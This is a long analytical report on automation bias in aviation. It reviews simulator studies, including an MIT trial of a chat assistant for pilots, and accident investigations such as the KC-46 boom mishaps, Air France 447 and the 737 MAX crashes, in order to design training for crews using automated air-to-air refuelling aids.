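Both groups also found the tasks equally difficult, and the aided students steered no better, even though the aid was supposed to free some of their attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior, and engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and likewise found no significant difference in mental workload. DLR's refuelling displays did reduce pilots' workload in the simulator, so an aid can help, but an air force should measure workload with each aid before relying on a reduction.

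Instead of students, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with computer screens in place of most dials (*Automation Bias*, 1998). In one trial, according to Aviation Today, the pilots received a false engine-fire warning on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indications that would accompany a real fire, so a pilot who shut the engine down on the warning alone would be making an error that a short check could have prevented.

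Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of the pilots more careful by making them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. Because the researchers found this link only after the experiment, it may be that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. A commander's announcement that crews will answer for their mistakes is unlikely to have much effect.

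When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who had shut down a healthy engine could sincerely describe a second indication of fire that had never appeared. The same might happen after a refuelling exercise, when an instructor asks a boom operator whether the receiver looked steady before contact. The answer is weak evidence of what the operator checked, and eye tracking or a recording of the screen would be better.

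### When the aid also chooses the action

DLR's closing-speed display shows a number and leaves the decision to the pilot. A version that advised "slow down" would take over part of that decision, and A3R decides and acts. Researchers call the share of the task that a system takes over its degree of automation. It rises as the system goes from gathering information to interpreting it, then to choosing an action and carrying it out.

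Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to give better results while it works and worse results when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work, but they knew less about the current situation and did worse when the automation failed.

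The meta-analysis measured these relationships by rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance after a failure (−0.34). The trade-off was much stronger (0.68 and −0.90) in six studies that compared an aid that only informs with one that also selects an action. One plausible reason is that people who choose their own actions have to keep track of the situation, which prepares them to take over.

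Only two of the six studies measured how people performed by hand after a failure, so the figure of −0.90 has little evidence behind it. Most of the 18 studies also used students. These limitations weaken what would otherwise be a strong argument for showing a receiver's pilot the closing speed instead of telling the pilot what to do about it.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators worked by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system, each more automated than the last. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse, and they scored higher on the researchers' measure of how well they understood the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model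 "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed while the aid kept working, so one would expect the aid to help. They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare that with performance during a failure. Its test of awareness asked operators which readings mattered, and a well-trained operator may know that without knowing the current readings. There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the expected trade-off.

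The objection about the valve seems decisive on the narrow point. In refuelling, a receiver that surges forward while A3R is working properly resembles the stuck valve, and A3R may well help the operator deal with it. But if A3R tracks a panel edge instead of the socket, the aid itself has failed. An air force could run a hundred successful trials of surging receivers without learning how operators respond to bad tracking.

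The critics have a good case on the wider point. In an earlier exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that the studies in the meta-analysis were the wrong kind to support conclusions about complex work. Wickens and colleagues themselves concede that the evidence from complex simulations "remains ambiguous". Refuelling doesn't quite match either body of research. Its crews are experienced professionals, like the nuclear operators, but they may have only seconds to respond to a failure, which gives their experience less chance to help. The trade-off is likely enough that an air force should test for it, but too uncertain to be the only basis for choosing which aid to buy.

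### Language models in the cockpit

The older experiments used aids that monitored a few gauges or recommended which button to press. It is less clear whether people treat a language model the same way. The fullest published cockpit evidence so far comes from the MIT simulator study by Arnold and colleagues.

The scenarios recreated the conditions of real accidents in the mountains. Each of the 23 volunteer pilots planned a flight out of Telluride in a fully loaded light aircraft. The temperature was 39°C, so the air was thin and the aircraft climbed poorly, and the wind made it tempting to take off towards a canyon. In one scenario the engine gave only part of its power, and the right decision was to stay on the ground. The only sign of the fault was the engine speed gauge, which showed 2,500 revolutions a minute instead of at least 2,650. In the next scenario the engine worked, and the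 pilot had to choose the safer direction for take-off, leave the flaps up as a 419-page handbook required, and climb to 14,500 feet.

One group had LISA, a warning system that compares the state of the flight with past accident reports and automatically gives short alerts. The other group could ask questions of a chat assistant that could look up the same documents. The assistant was built on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024.

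No pilot with the chat assistant passed the engine scenario, compared with 80% of those with LISA. In the other scenario, all the pilots with LISA reached a safe height, as did four of the eleven with the chat assistant. The other seven crashed.

Only two of those eleven consulted the assistant in that scenario. It gave them the wrong flap setting, and both crashed. Extending the flaps a little helps most training aircraft take off, and the model wrongly applied that rule to this one. Most of the pilots also believed the rule applied, so the assistant reinforced their mistake instead of correcting it.

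Wrong advice that agrees with a pilot's own mistake is harder to guard against than advice that looks odd, because it gives the pilot no reason to open the handbook. Instructors could look for such cases in advance by identifying where the new aircraft behaves differently from the one its pilots used to fly, then testing the assistant on those differences.

The other nine pilots had given up on the assistant after the first scenario. Many users complained that its answers were too long. Five of the nine still crashed, so bad advice contributed to only two of the group's seven crashes. Giving up on the assistant was probably not under-reliance, given the answers that the other two pilots received. A clearer case of under-reliance occurred in the LISA group, where one new pilot deliberately ignored the system's advice and later blamed it for failing to prevent the accidents.

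No group flew without AI, so the study cannot show whether the chat assistant was worse than no assistant. LISA's alerts also closely matched the traps, warning about the dangerous runway and reminding pilots to set the flaps. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are trivial for a pilot who has the right information. LISA's success therefore shows how much a correct, timely prompt can help, but it is weaker evidence that LISA would spot a danger nobody had prepared it for. The results also exclude any pilot who declined to fly, which would have been a safe decision.

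Much stronger language models have since replaced Claude 3 Opus, and a current one might well find the right flap setting. Pilots would get fewer wrong answers, but they would still have to recognise the ones that remained, and a more capable model's errors may be more convincing.

Two other trials included the comparison that the MIT study lacked. One is the Stanford and US Air Force trial in a Learjet, whose results are still to come. According to FlightGlobal, the trial also measured how the assistant affected the pilots' workload and decisions.

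The second trial was part of a European project called JARVIS. DLR (2025) tested 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator with AIR-DA, an assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA follows the radio exchanges with air traffic control and helps the pilot keep to instructions. Later in the flight, it supports decisions in cruise and preparations for landing. Each pilot flew three situations, once with the assistant and once without, while DLR recorded where they looked and what they decided. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the findings should show how far such an assistant can support a pilot flying an airliner alone. DLR finished the flights in October 2025, but its November announcement gave no results.

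Both trials should show whether the assistants are useful, but neither account mentions giving the pilots deliberately wrong advice. If the assistants performed well throughout, the results won't show how often a pilot would catch a mistake. DLR's eye tracking may still give a hint, by showing whether pilots looked less at their other instruments when AIR-DA was on.

DLR also asked its pilots how much they trusted the assistant. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust ratings do not show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid but still made errors by following it.

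Researchers have not agreed on a better measure, and 20 of the 22 studies tested novices. Most of the studies had people decide in several steps, for instance by answering, seeing the AI's advice and then answering again. This makes it easy to see when advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, but a pilot closing on a drogue has no time to answer twice. For critical phases of flight, the useful measurement is how the same pilot acts when the aid is wrong compared with when it is right.

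### When a better aid makes up for worse checking

If people check a reliable aid less, does improving the aid make refuelling safer? A hypothetical sum shows how to work it out. The harm comes from errors that the aid makes and the crew fails to catch, so the rate of uncaught errors is

*uncaught errors per contact = the aid's error rate × the share that the crew misses*

Suppose an automatic boom system makes a dangerous error once in 500 contacts and the operators catch 70% of these errors, so one gets through in about 1,670 contacts. A new version makes a dangerous error once in 5,000 contacts, and the operators now see so few that they check less and catch only 20%. One error then gets through in 6,250 contacts, which makes the receivers nearly four times safer even though the operators have become much worse supervisors.

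The general rule follows from setting the two rates against each other. The new aid is safer when

*old error rate ÷ new error rate > new share missed ÷ old share missed*

In the example, the aid's error rate fell tenfold while the share of its errors that operators missed rose from 30% to 80%, or about 2.7 times. Overall, about a quarter as many errors got past the operators as before. Fewer would have got through even if the operators had stopped checking altogether, because the share missed can't rise above 100%, which is 3.3 times the original 30%. If a new aid cuts the error rate by a factor smaller than 3.3, bad enough checking can still undo the gain.

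| The aid errs once in | Errors the crew catches | One error gets through in |
|---|---|---|
| 500 contacts | 70% | about 1,670 contacts |
| 1,000 contacts | 20% | 1,250 contacts |
| 5,000 contacts | 20% | 6,250 contacts |
| 5,000 contacts | none | 5,000 contacts |
| 500 contacts | 95% | 10,000 contacts |

A modest upgrade can therefore be worse than none. If the new aid makes half as many errors but operators catch only 20% of them, down from 70%, more errors get through than before. Operators would have to catch 40% to break even.

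Crews who are good at catching an aid's errors have the most to lose from over-relying on it. Operators who catch 95% of the old aid's errors let one through in every 10,000 contacts. If the tenfold improvement in the aid lowered their catch rate to 20%, more errors would get through than before. An air force with excellent boom operators therefore needs stronger evidence for a new aid than one with mediocre operators, because it is giving up a better safeguard.

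Nobody has published catch rates for boom operators supervising A3R, so it is uncertain whether such low rates are realistic. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to announce and rejected about 35% of its wrong advice. They met twelve failures in little more than an hour. An operator who met one failure in several years might do worse, though training and experience could also make a professional do better.

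The calculation also assumes that all uncaught errors are equally harmful. In the original example, the old aid leads to 3.75 times as many uncaught errors as the new one. If the new aid's uncaught errors do more than 3.75 times as much harm on average, the new aid is worse overall. That could happen if engineers removed the errors that occur in clear daylight, when a crew has the time and visibility to recover, and left those that occur in cloud close to the receiver.

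The catch rate may fall in a similar way. The errors that remain in a good aid are likely to be ones that people also find hard to see. Glare on a shared camera can mislead both the software and the operator, just as the flap setting misled both the model and the pilots. In that case the catch rate would fall even if the operator watched as closely as ever, and urging operators to be more vigilant would not restore it.

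Checking can also introduce errors, because a suspicious operator will sometimes stop the aid when it is right. If this happens once in 1,000 contacts, it happens more often than an error gets through in the first example. Most of these stops would only require a second approach, provided that the operator moves the boom clear. But a receiver's pilot who wrongly dismisses a warning to break away could lose the aircraft. An air force should therefore count wrongly rejected warnings separately from needless stops, and should not try to raise the catch rate regardless of how often these errors occur.

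The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. Suppose an operator supervises 300 contacts a year. With the old aid, the operator would see an error about once every 20 months. With the new one, the operator would see an error about once in nearly 17 years, and about five operators in six would see none in their first three years. Records of daily operations would show many successful contacts but almost nothing about whether operators were still checking the aid. To measure the catch rate, an air force would have to inject failures in a simulator when operators don't expect them and count how many they catch.

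## What accidents and other professions add

Most people in those experiments faced no danger. Accident investigators study crews whose lives were at stake, and can often use recorded data to time the machine's and the operator's actions to a tenth of a second. They also find causes that an experiment on checking leaves out, such as a control that moves too easily or a manual that omits a whole system. In several well-known accidents involving automation, the crew ignored a correct warning or did not know what the automation was doing, though people often blame such accidents on over-reliance.

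### Four stuck refuelling booms

In four accidents between October 2022 and July 2025, the boom of a US KC-46A tanker jammed in a fighter's fuel socket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to about $33 million. Two of the booms broke off and fell, one in California and one into the Atlantic.

The KC-46's boom uses ordinary control software that does less than A3R. The operator flies the boom to the socket by hand. Once the nozzle is in, the software measures the sideways force on it and steers the boom to keep that force low, so the operator can let go of the stick. Steering returns to the operator at the disconnect.

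The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) uses the boom computer's data to time each step of the first accident. The tanker was refuelling an F-15E at about 320 knots, close to the boom's limit of 325. As the speed slowly rose, the tanker's pilot cut the engines almost to idle without telling the boom operator or the fighter's pilot. The fighter was already using extra power, because the KC-46's boom is stiff and a receiver has to push hard to slide it inwards. When the tanker slowed, the fighter surged forward at up to half a metre per second, and the software disconnected the boom.

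A tenth of a second later, the operator unknowingly began to command the boom upwards with the stick while the nozzle was still in the socket. The movement coincided with the operator pressing a radio switch on the same stick to tell the fighter to move back. Tilting the stick by only 2 degrees puts about 500 lb of force on the nozzle. The force soon passed 2,400 lb, the most the sensor could measure, and wedged the nozzle in place.

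When the nozzle came free, the boom flew up at 74 degrees a second. The software began to slow it but stopped after a tenth of a second, because it shuts down when the boom moves faster than 25 degrees a second. The boom hit the tanker's tail 4.9 seconds after the disconnect.

A "HI-LOAD" warning had appeared for 1.3 seconds, in poor contrast and outside the boom operator's direct view. It went out because the force rose beyond the sensor's range. A second boom operator was watching another screen, and neither operator noticed the warning.

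Training had not prepared the boom operators for a jammed nozzle. They practised breakaways in a simulator that could not reproduce a jam or show the warning. When the board tried to repeat the accident in it, pulling the stick fully up produced only 15 lb of force, and the nozzle slid out as soon as the operator retracted it. One paragraph of the written guidance required operators to be ready to fly the boom away immediately on disconnect. Another, missing from the KC-46's own manuals, required them to centre the controls if they suspected a jam. The board decided that the operator could not reasonably have recognised and corrected the problem in the time available.

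The operator was carrying out the emergency procedure and steering the boom without knowing it, so automation complacency does not describe this accident. In 2018, air force testers had already reported the stiff boom, the sensitive stick and the software's tendency to shut down.

The other three accidents followed a similar course, with one instructive difference.

| Accident | What the boom operator did | Result | Damage |
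|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, F-15E | Raised the boom without knowing it | Boom hit the tanker's tail | $8.3 million |
| November 2022, F-22 | Jammed the nozzle by moving the stick, then centred the stick | Nozzle broke | $0.1 million |
| August 2024, F-15E | Tried to fly the stuck boom upwards | Boom hit the tail and broke off | $14.4 million |
| July 2025, F-22 | Jammed the nozzle by moving the stick, then could not retract it | Boom hit the tail and broke off | $10.0 million |

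In the November 2022 mishap, the boom operator centred the stick after calling the breakaway, which let the nozzle come out with less force. The head of the investigation board thought this had averted a much worse accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Boom Blamed for 3 Refueling Mishaps*. *Boom Operator and F-22 Pilot Errors Combined in $10 Million KC-46 Mishap*, from the same magazine, reports that the board for the July 2025 mishap thought the nozzle would probably have freed itself if the operator had waited. That operator was an instructor with more than 1,000 flight hours, so experience alone does not teach operators how to respond to a stuck nozzle. They need to practise on a simulator that can reproduce one.

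The remote camera view mattered most in the November 2022 mishap. The board found that the grey image lacked detail and depth, which made it "impossible" for the operator to check that the nozzle was clear (quoted in Task & Purpose's *Stuck fuel probe caused trio of mishaps in Air Force's newest tanker*). In the August 2024 mishap, the larger problem was that the operator did not understand how the boom's control software would respond to the stick. The investigators found that the manuals and training materials barely discussed this.

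Anyone planning a course from these accidents should read the full reports. Air Mobility Command's press release, *KC-46A aircraft accident investigations released*, attributes the October 2022 accident to the F-15E pilot's not allowing for the stiff boom. It omits that the tanker pilot reduced power without announcing it, which the board had named as a contributing factor. For the November accident, the release describes the boom operator's "failure to verify" that the nozzle was clear, but the board's wording was "unable to verify", according to The War Zone's *KC-46's Refueling Boom "Nozzle Binding" Issues Are Costing The USAF*. A trainer who had only the release would tell operators to look more carefully at the picture, even though it could not show them whether the nozzle was clear.

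The command has introduced special training for refuelling fighters and enlarged the refuelling envelope from 6 to 10 feet to give operators more time. If the larger envelope gives a receiver 4 more feet to drift through, it adds about 2.3 seconds at the closing speed in the October 2022 accident. Taylor (2026) reports in *KC-46 tanker upgrades to be accelerated by U.S. Air Force, Boeing* that the new vision system, with better cameras, should start reaching the fleet in early 2028.

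A3R retracts the boom and flies it clear automatically, which could remove the handover that caused trouble on the KC-46. Its operators would still need to know what happens if they touch the stick while the software is steering, and to have experienced it in a simulator.

### When airliner crews lost track of the automation

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain had left two copilots alone in the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. All 228 people aboard died.

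The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, found that the crew of Air France Flight 447 never connected the missing airspeed with the procedure for it. Neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA attributed the excessive control movements partly to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, which the lack of training made worse.

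The autopilot had no reliable speed data, so it was reasonable for it to disconnect. The crew then failed to take over successfully, as Bainbridge would have expected, but the loss of manual skill only partly explains this. A correct stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA also thought that the flight director, a cockpit display, might have made the crew believe their actions were appropriate. Within a few minutes, the same pilots may have followed a misleading aid while failing to act on a correct one. Telling them beforehand to trust automation less would not have shown them which aid to follow.

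The Asiana 214 crash is closer to a case of over-reliance. On 6 July 2013, its crew was flying a Boeing 777 towards San Francisco by eye and was too high. The pilot selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. According to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the automatic throttle then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer maintained the aircraft's speed. The aircraft slowed, sank and struck a seawall short of the runway, killing three people.

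The pilot expected the throttle to add power if the aircraft became too slow, but it did not do so in HOLD mode. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, a board member said that the pilot's training "may have misled him". The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to watch the airspeed and abandoning the approach too late. It also criticised Boeing's documents and Asiana's training for not describing the automation adequately.

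The NTSB's vice chairman said the crew had over-relied on systems they "did not fully understand". Over-reliance and poor understanding need different training. More frequent airspeed checks would have caught the problem whatever its cause, while pilots given a better explanation of HOLD would have known when those checks mattered most. DLR's speed-hold mode could surprise a receiver's pilot in the same way.

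The pilot also did not call out the change of mode, an easy safeguard that would have given his colleague more chance to question it. The NTSB later recommended that Asiana reinforce those callouts. A boom operator could announce each change of A3R's mode for the same reason.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. A system called MCAS had pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The crew could hardly have relied too much on MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual and their training.

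Indonesia's investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections until the aircraft dived. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric motor that MCAS used, and they reached their destination. A general remedy therefore existed, but a crew had to recognise the problem amid several alarms before using it.

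Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines how to recognise and stop the unwanted nose-down movement, so this crew had guidance that the first crew had lacked. They switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. Their American and French counterparts accepted that it was a cause but argued that the report had neglected the crew's performance, including how they managed the aircraft's speed.

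Boeing arguably relied too much on pilots when it assumed that a crew would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. An air force could make the same mistake with A3R by freezing its tracking in a simulator while every other display remains normal. A failed camera might also cause a wrong distance reading, a warning tone and a puzzled call from the receiver's pilot, and operators need to practise handling all of these at once.

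### A driver, a missile crew and radiologists

The crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a much clearer case of automation complacency. Uber was testing self-driving software with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The software detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. When it recognised an emergency, it waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless braking. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

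The driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the distraction as the main cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency. The company had removed the second employee from its test cars and disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

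Boom operators work under closer supervision than that driver did and are unlikely to watch television during a contact, so the case is more useful as a warning about staffing. An air force that saved money by giving the operator less support could recreate Uber's arrangement, though the two operators who missed the KC-46's warning show that adding a second operator does not fully solve the problem.

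Patriot missile crews made a commission error in Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a US battery's software classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew shot it down, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, noted in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

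Instructors had good reason to teach these crews to act quickly, because the crews expected missile attacks in which hesitation could be fatal. The harm came from not also showing them examples of the software being wrong. A receiver's pilot who learns to obey every "move forward" prompt at once would have the same gap in training and would have far less than a minute to discover it.

Wrong advice also misleads people who can take their time, so time pressure is not the whole explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced,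 the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience helped considerably, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was bad. The study had only five experts, and the aid's 30% error rate was far higher than most hospitals would accept in practice. Still, the result is evidence that an air force would need special training even if it gave A3R only to its most senior operators.

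Hernström and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of aid more recently in a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. They compared ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, with screening in which software marked suspicious areas and decided which images needed a second reader. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings with the software. The software may well have misled some radiologists, but they found more cancers overall.

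### Rejecting correct data

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but people in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator also linked the airliner to a military identification signal that had probably come from another aircraft.

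The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as intended. It attributed much of the error to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. The outcome was under-reliance, but there is no sign that anyone considered the altitude reading and decided it was false. The display showed altitude as a number, so operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

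An arrow showing the direction of movement would probably have helped that crew more than a lecture on trusting Aegis. The same may be true of a closing-speed display in refuelling. A pilot who expects the receiver to slow down might misread a changing number, and a symbol for "still accelerating" would make that mistake less likely.

### What accidents cannot show

Investigators see few of the flights on which a crew rightly relied on automation, which can make reliance look more dangerous than it is. Suppose crews using a decision aid make 100,000 refuelling contacts, following its advice in 99,000 and rejecting it in 1,000. Nine accidents happen after crews follow the advice and one after a crew rejects it. The accident rate is then one in 11,000 contacts when crews follow the advice and one in 1,000 when they reject it, but someone who read only the accident reports would conclude that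 crews trust the aid too much.

Even those rates would not show whether rejecting the aid caused harm, because crews might reject it mainly on rough nights, when accidents are more likely whatever they do. To find out, an air force would have to compare contacts made in similar conditions.

The KC-46 accidents lack that context. The War Zone points out that nobody outside the air force knows how often nozzles jam on the KC-46 compared with older tankers. The four accidents also don't show how often an operator moves the stick during a contact without causing an accident. The Patriot has the same problem on a larger scale. The Defense Science Board reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in Iraq, which gave Patriot units millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Three deaths were too many, but even a very low error rate could have produced them.

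Accidents are also a poor guide to which errors are common. Investigators thoroughly examine a mistake that destroys an aircraft, but in smoother air the same mistake may lead only to a second approach that nobody records. The Lion Air flight on the day before the crash produced much of the information that investigators later needed, but it landed safely and the aircraft returned to service.

Airlines fill some of this gap by putting trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record errors and how crews catch them. Observers could also fly with tanker crews, although people may check more carefully when someone is watching. Using data from the KC-46's boom computer would be less intrusive. The computer recorded the stick's movements and the force on the nozzle in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct a five-second accident. The same analysis of several thousand uneventful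 contacts would show how often operators unintentionally steer against the software, and whether those operators need retraining or the stick needs a redesign.

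## Teaching crews when to trust the AI and when to override it

Before an air force trains crews to use an aid, it has to decide what they should be able to do by the end of training. An instructor can rehearse, and a simulator can record, an objective such as "notice a frozen display at least 10 m from the boom, and stop", whereas "trust the display appropriately" is too vague to teach. To write specific objectives, someone has to break refuelling into steps and work out what the pilot needs to know at each one.

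### From tasks to objectives

Lachmann and colleagues did this for drogue refuelling before DLR built its displays. They drew on the literature and interviews with four test pilots, six Tornado pilots and ten Eurofighter pilots to write a hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into steps and sub-steps. The analysis gave them a list of what a pilot must know to stay aware of the situation.

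An instructor can use such a list to plan training by asking how the pilot could find out each item if the aid were wrong, then teaching that method. If no method exists, training will not help much, and the air force needs a second sensor or a stricter limit on when crews may use the aid.

The table below does this for a pilot who uses a closing-speed display while approaching a boom. The entries are illustrative and follow NATO's procedure for boom refuelling.

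| Step | What the pilot needs to know | How to check without the display |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the pre-contact position | Whether the aircraft is still moving towards the tanker | The tanker stays the same size in the windscreen |
| Move forward | Closing speed and distance | The time between the boom operator's distance calls |
| Hold the contact position | Drift in any direction | The lights under the tanker |
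| Disconnect | Whether the boom is clear | The operator's call and a look at the boom |

A task analysis can also reveal that an aid conflicts with existing training. *Pilots' Gaze Behavior During Simulated Helicopter Air-to-Air Refueling* (Schmidt, Greiwe and Jusko, 2024) explains that instructors tell helicopter pilots not to focus on the drogue, because pilots who chase its movements tend to over-control and miss. Yet one of DLR's headset displays highlights the drogue. It helped fighter pilots, but a helicopter pilot who has learned to judge position from the tanker itself might find a highlighted drogue hard to ignore. A course for helicopter crews would need an objective about where to look, and an instructor could use eye tracking to check whether pilots meet it.

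### One failure, worked through

Most boom damage comes from receivers that close too fast, so a faulty closing-speed display is a good failure to start with. Suppose a pilot leaves the pre-contact position, 15 m behind the nozzle, planning to close at 2 knots, or about 1 metre per second. The display freezes at 2 knots, and the pilot adds slightly too much power, which raises the closing speed to 4 knots. The aircraft will reach the nozzle in about 7 seconds instead of the 15 or so the pilot expects.

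The pilot can detect the error from the time between the boom operator's distance calls. If the operator calls when the receiver starts forward and again at 10 m, the calls should come about 5 seconds apart. At 4 knots they come 2.4 seconds apart, and the pilot can count this without looking away from the tanker. The check works only if the operator judges distance independently of the display, because if the display and the operator's screen use the same measurement, both will be wrong.

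With 10 m to go, the receiver will arrive in just under 5 seconds. A pilot who takes one second to notice the early call and another to decide what it means has covered about 4 m, which leaves nearly 6 m to slow down. A pilot who misses that call and reacts to the next one, at 5 m, has less than 1 m left after the same two seconds.

The course should therefore teach pilots to treat the 10 m call as the last chance for an ordinary stop. The pilot reduces power, tells the operator and drops back to the pre-contact position. If the aircraft is still closing fast at 5 m, either crew calls a breakaway without discussing the cause.

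Two seconds is little time to respond to a failure the pilot has never seen. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives about 20 seconds as the usual length of the mental disruption after a startling event. A startled pilot would reach the boom long before recovering, so the pilot needs to have practised the response already.

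To rehearse disagreements between the display and the operator, an instructor could run a dozen simulated approaches and freeze the display on one of them without warning. On another, the display correctly shows 4 knots, and the pilot has to slow down. On a third, the display is right but the operator makes the 10 m call too early. The pilot should slow or stop on all three. This teaches the pilot to stop when the sources disagree, rather than spend the remaining seconds working out which one is wrong. The simulator records when the pilot reduces power and how close the aircraft comes.

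The parts of the simulation unrelated to the aid also have to look realistic. When the drogue in DLR's helicopter simulator did not bob about, pilots rushed at it instead of waiting for a lull as they usually do, so Schmidt and colleagues added random movement. Without it, trainees would have practised rushing the drogue, which they must not do in flight.

### Being told about failures and meeting them

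Explaining how an aid fails is the cheapest kind of training, but it is weak by itself. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its bad advice. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested whether people learn more by experiencing the failures themselves.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it failed to announce two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had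 caught.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked the missed fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The students with that experience had also checked the system's readings about a third more often when no alarm was on.

When the aid missed a second fault, the difference almost disappeared, at 22% against 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. In refuelling, though, the first missed alert may damage the aircraft, so it is better for crews to experience it in a simulator.

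The training did not reduce the other kind of error, which is following a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between those who had learned that the alarm could fail to sound and the others. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees who had been given wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely between alarms.

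An instructor who freezes the speed display ten times prepares a pilot for frozen speeds, and perhaps for little else. If the display also shows advice to continue or slow down, the course has to include wrong advice as well as missing warnings. An A3R operator who has practised handling a system that loses track of the socket would still need to practise handling one that tracks the wrong part of the receiver.

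A larger experiment suggests that seeing an aid give one wrong diagnosis can make people less likely to follow a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 students work with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. It made no significant difference whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses had come before the final error.

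Even the students without that experience did far better than the 74% in the earlier study. The experiments differed in several ways, so nobody can be sure why, but it may be because the 88 students first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand. If so, people who can do the job themselves are better at noticing when a machine has done it badly, which is a reason to teach refuelling without the aid first.

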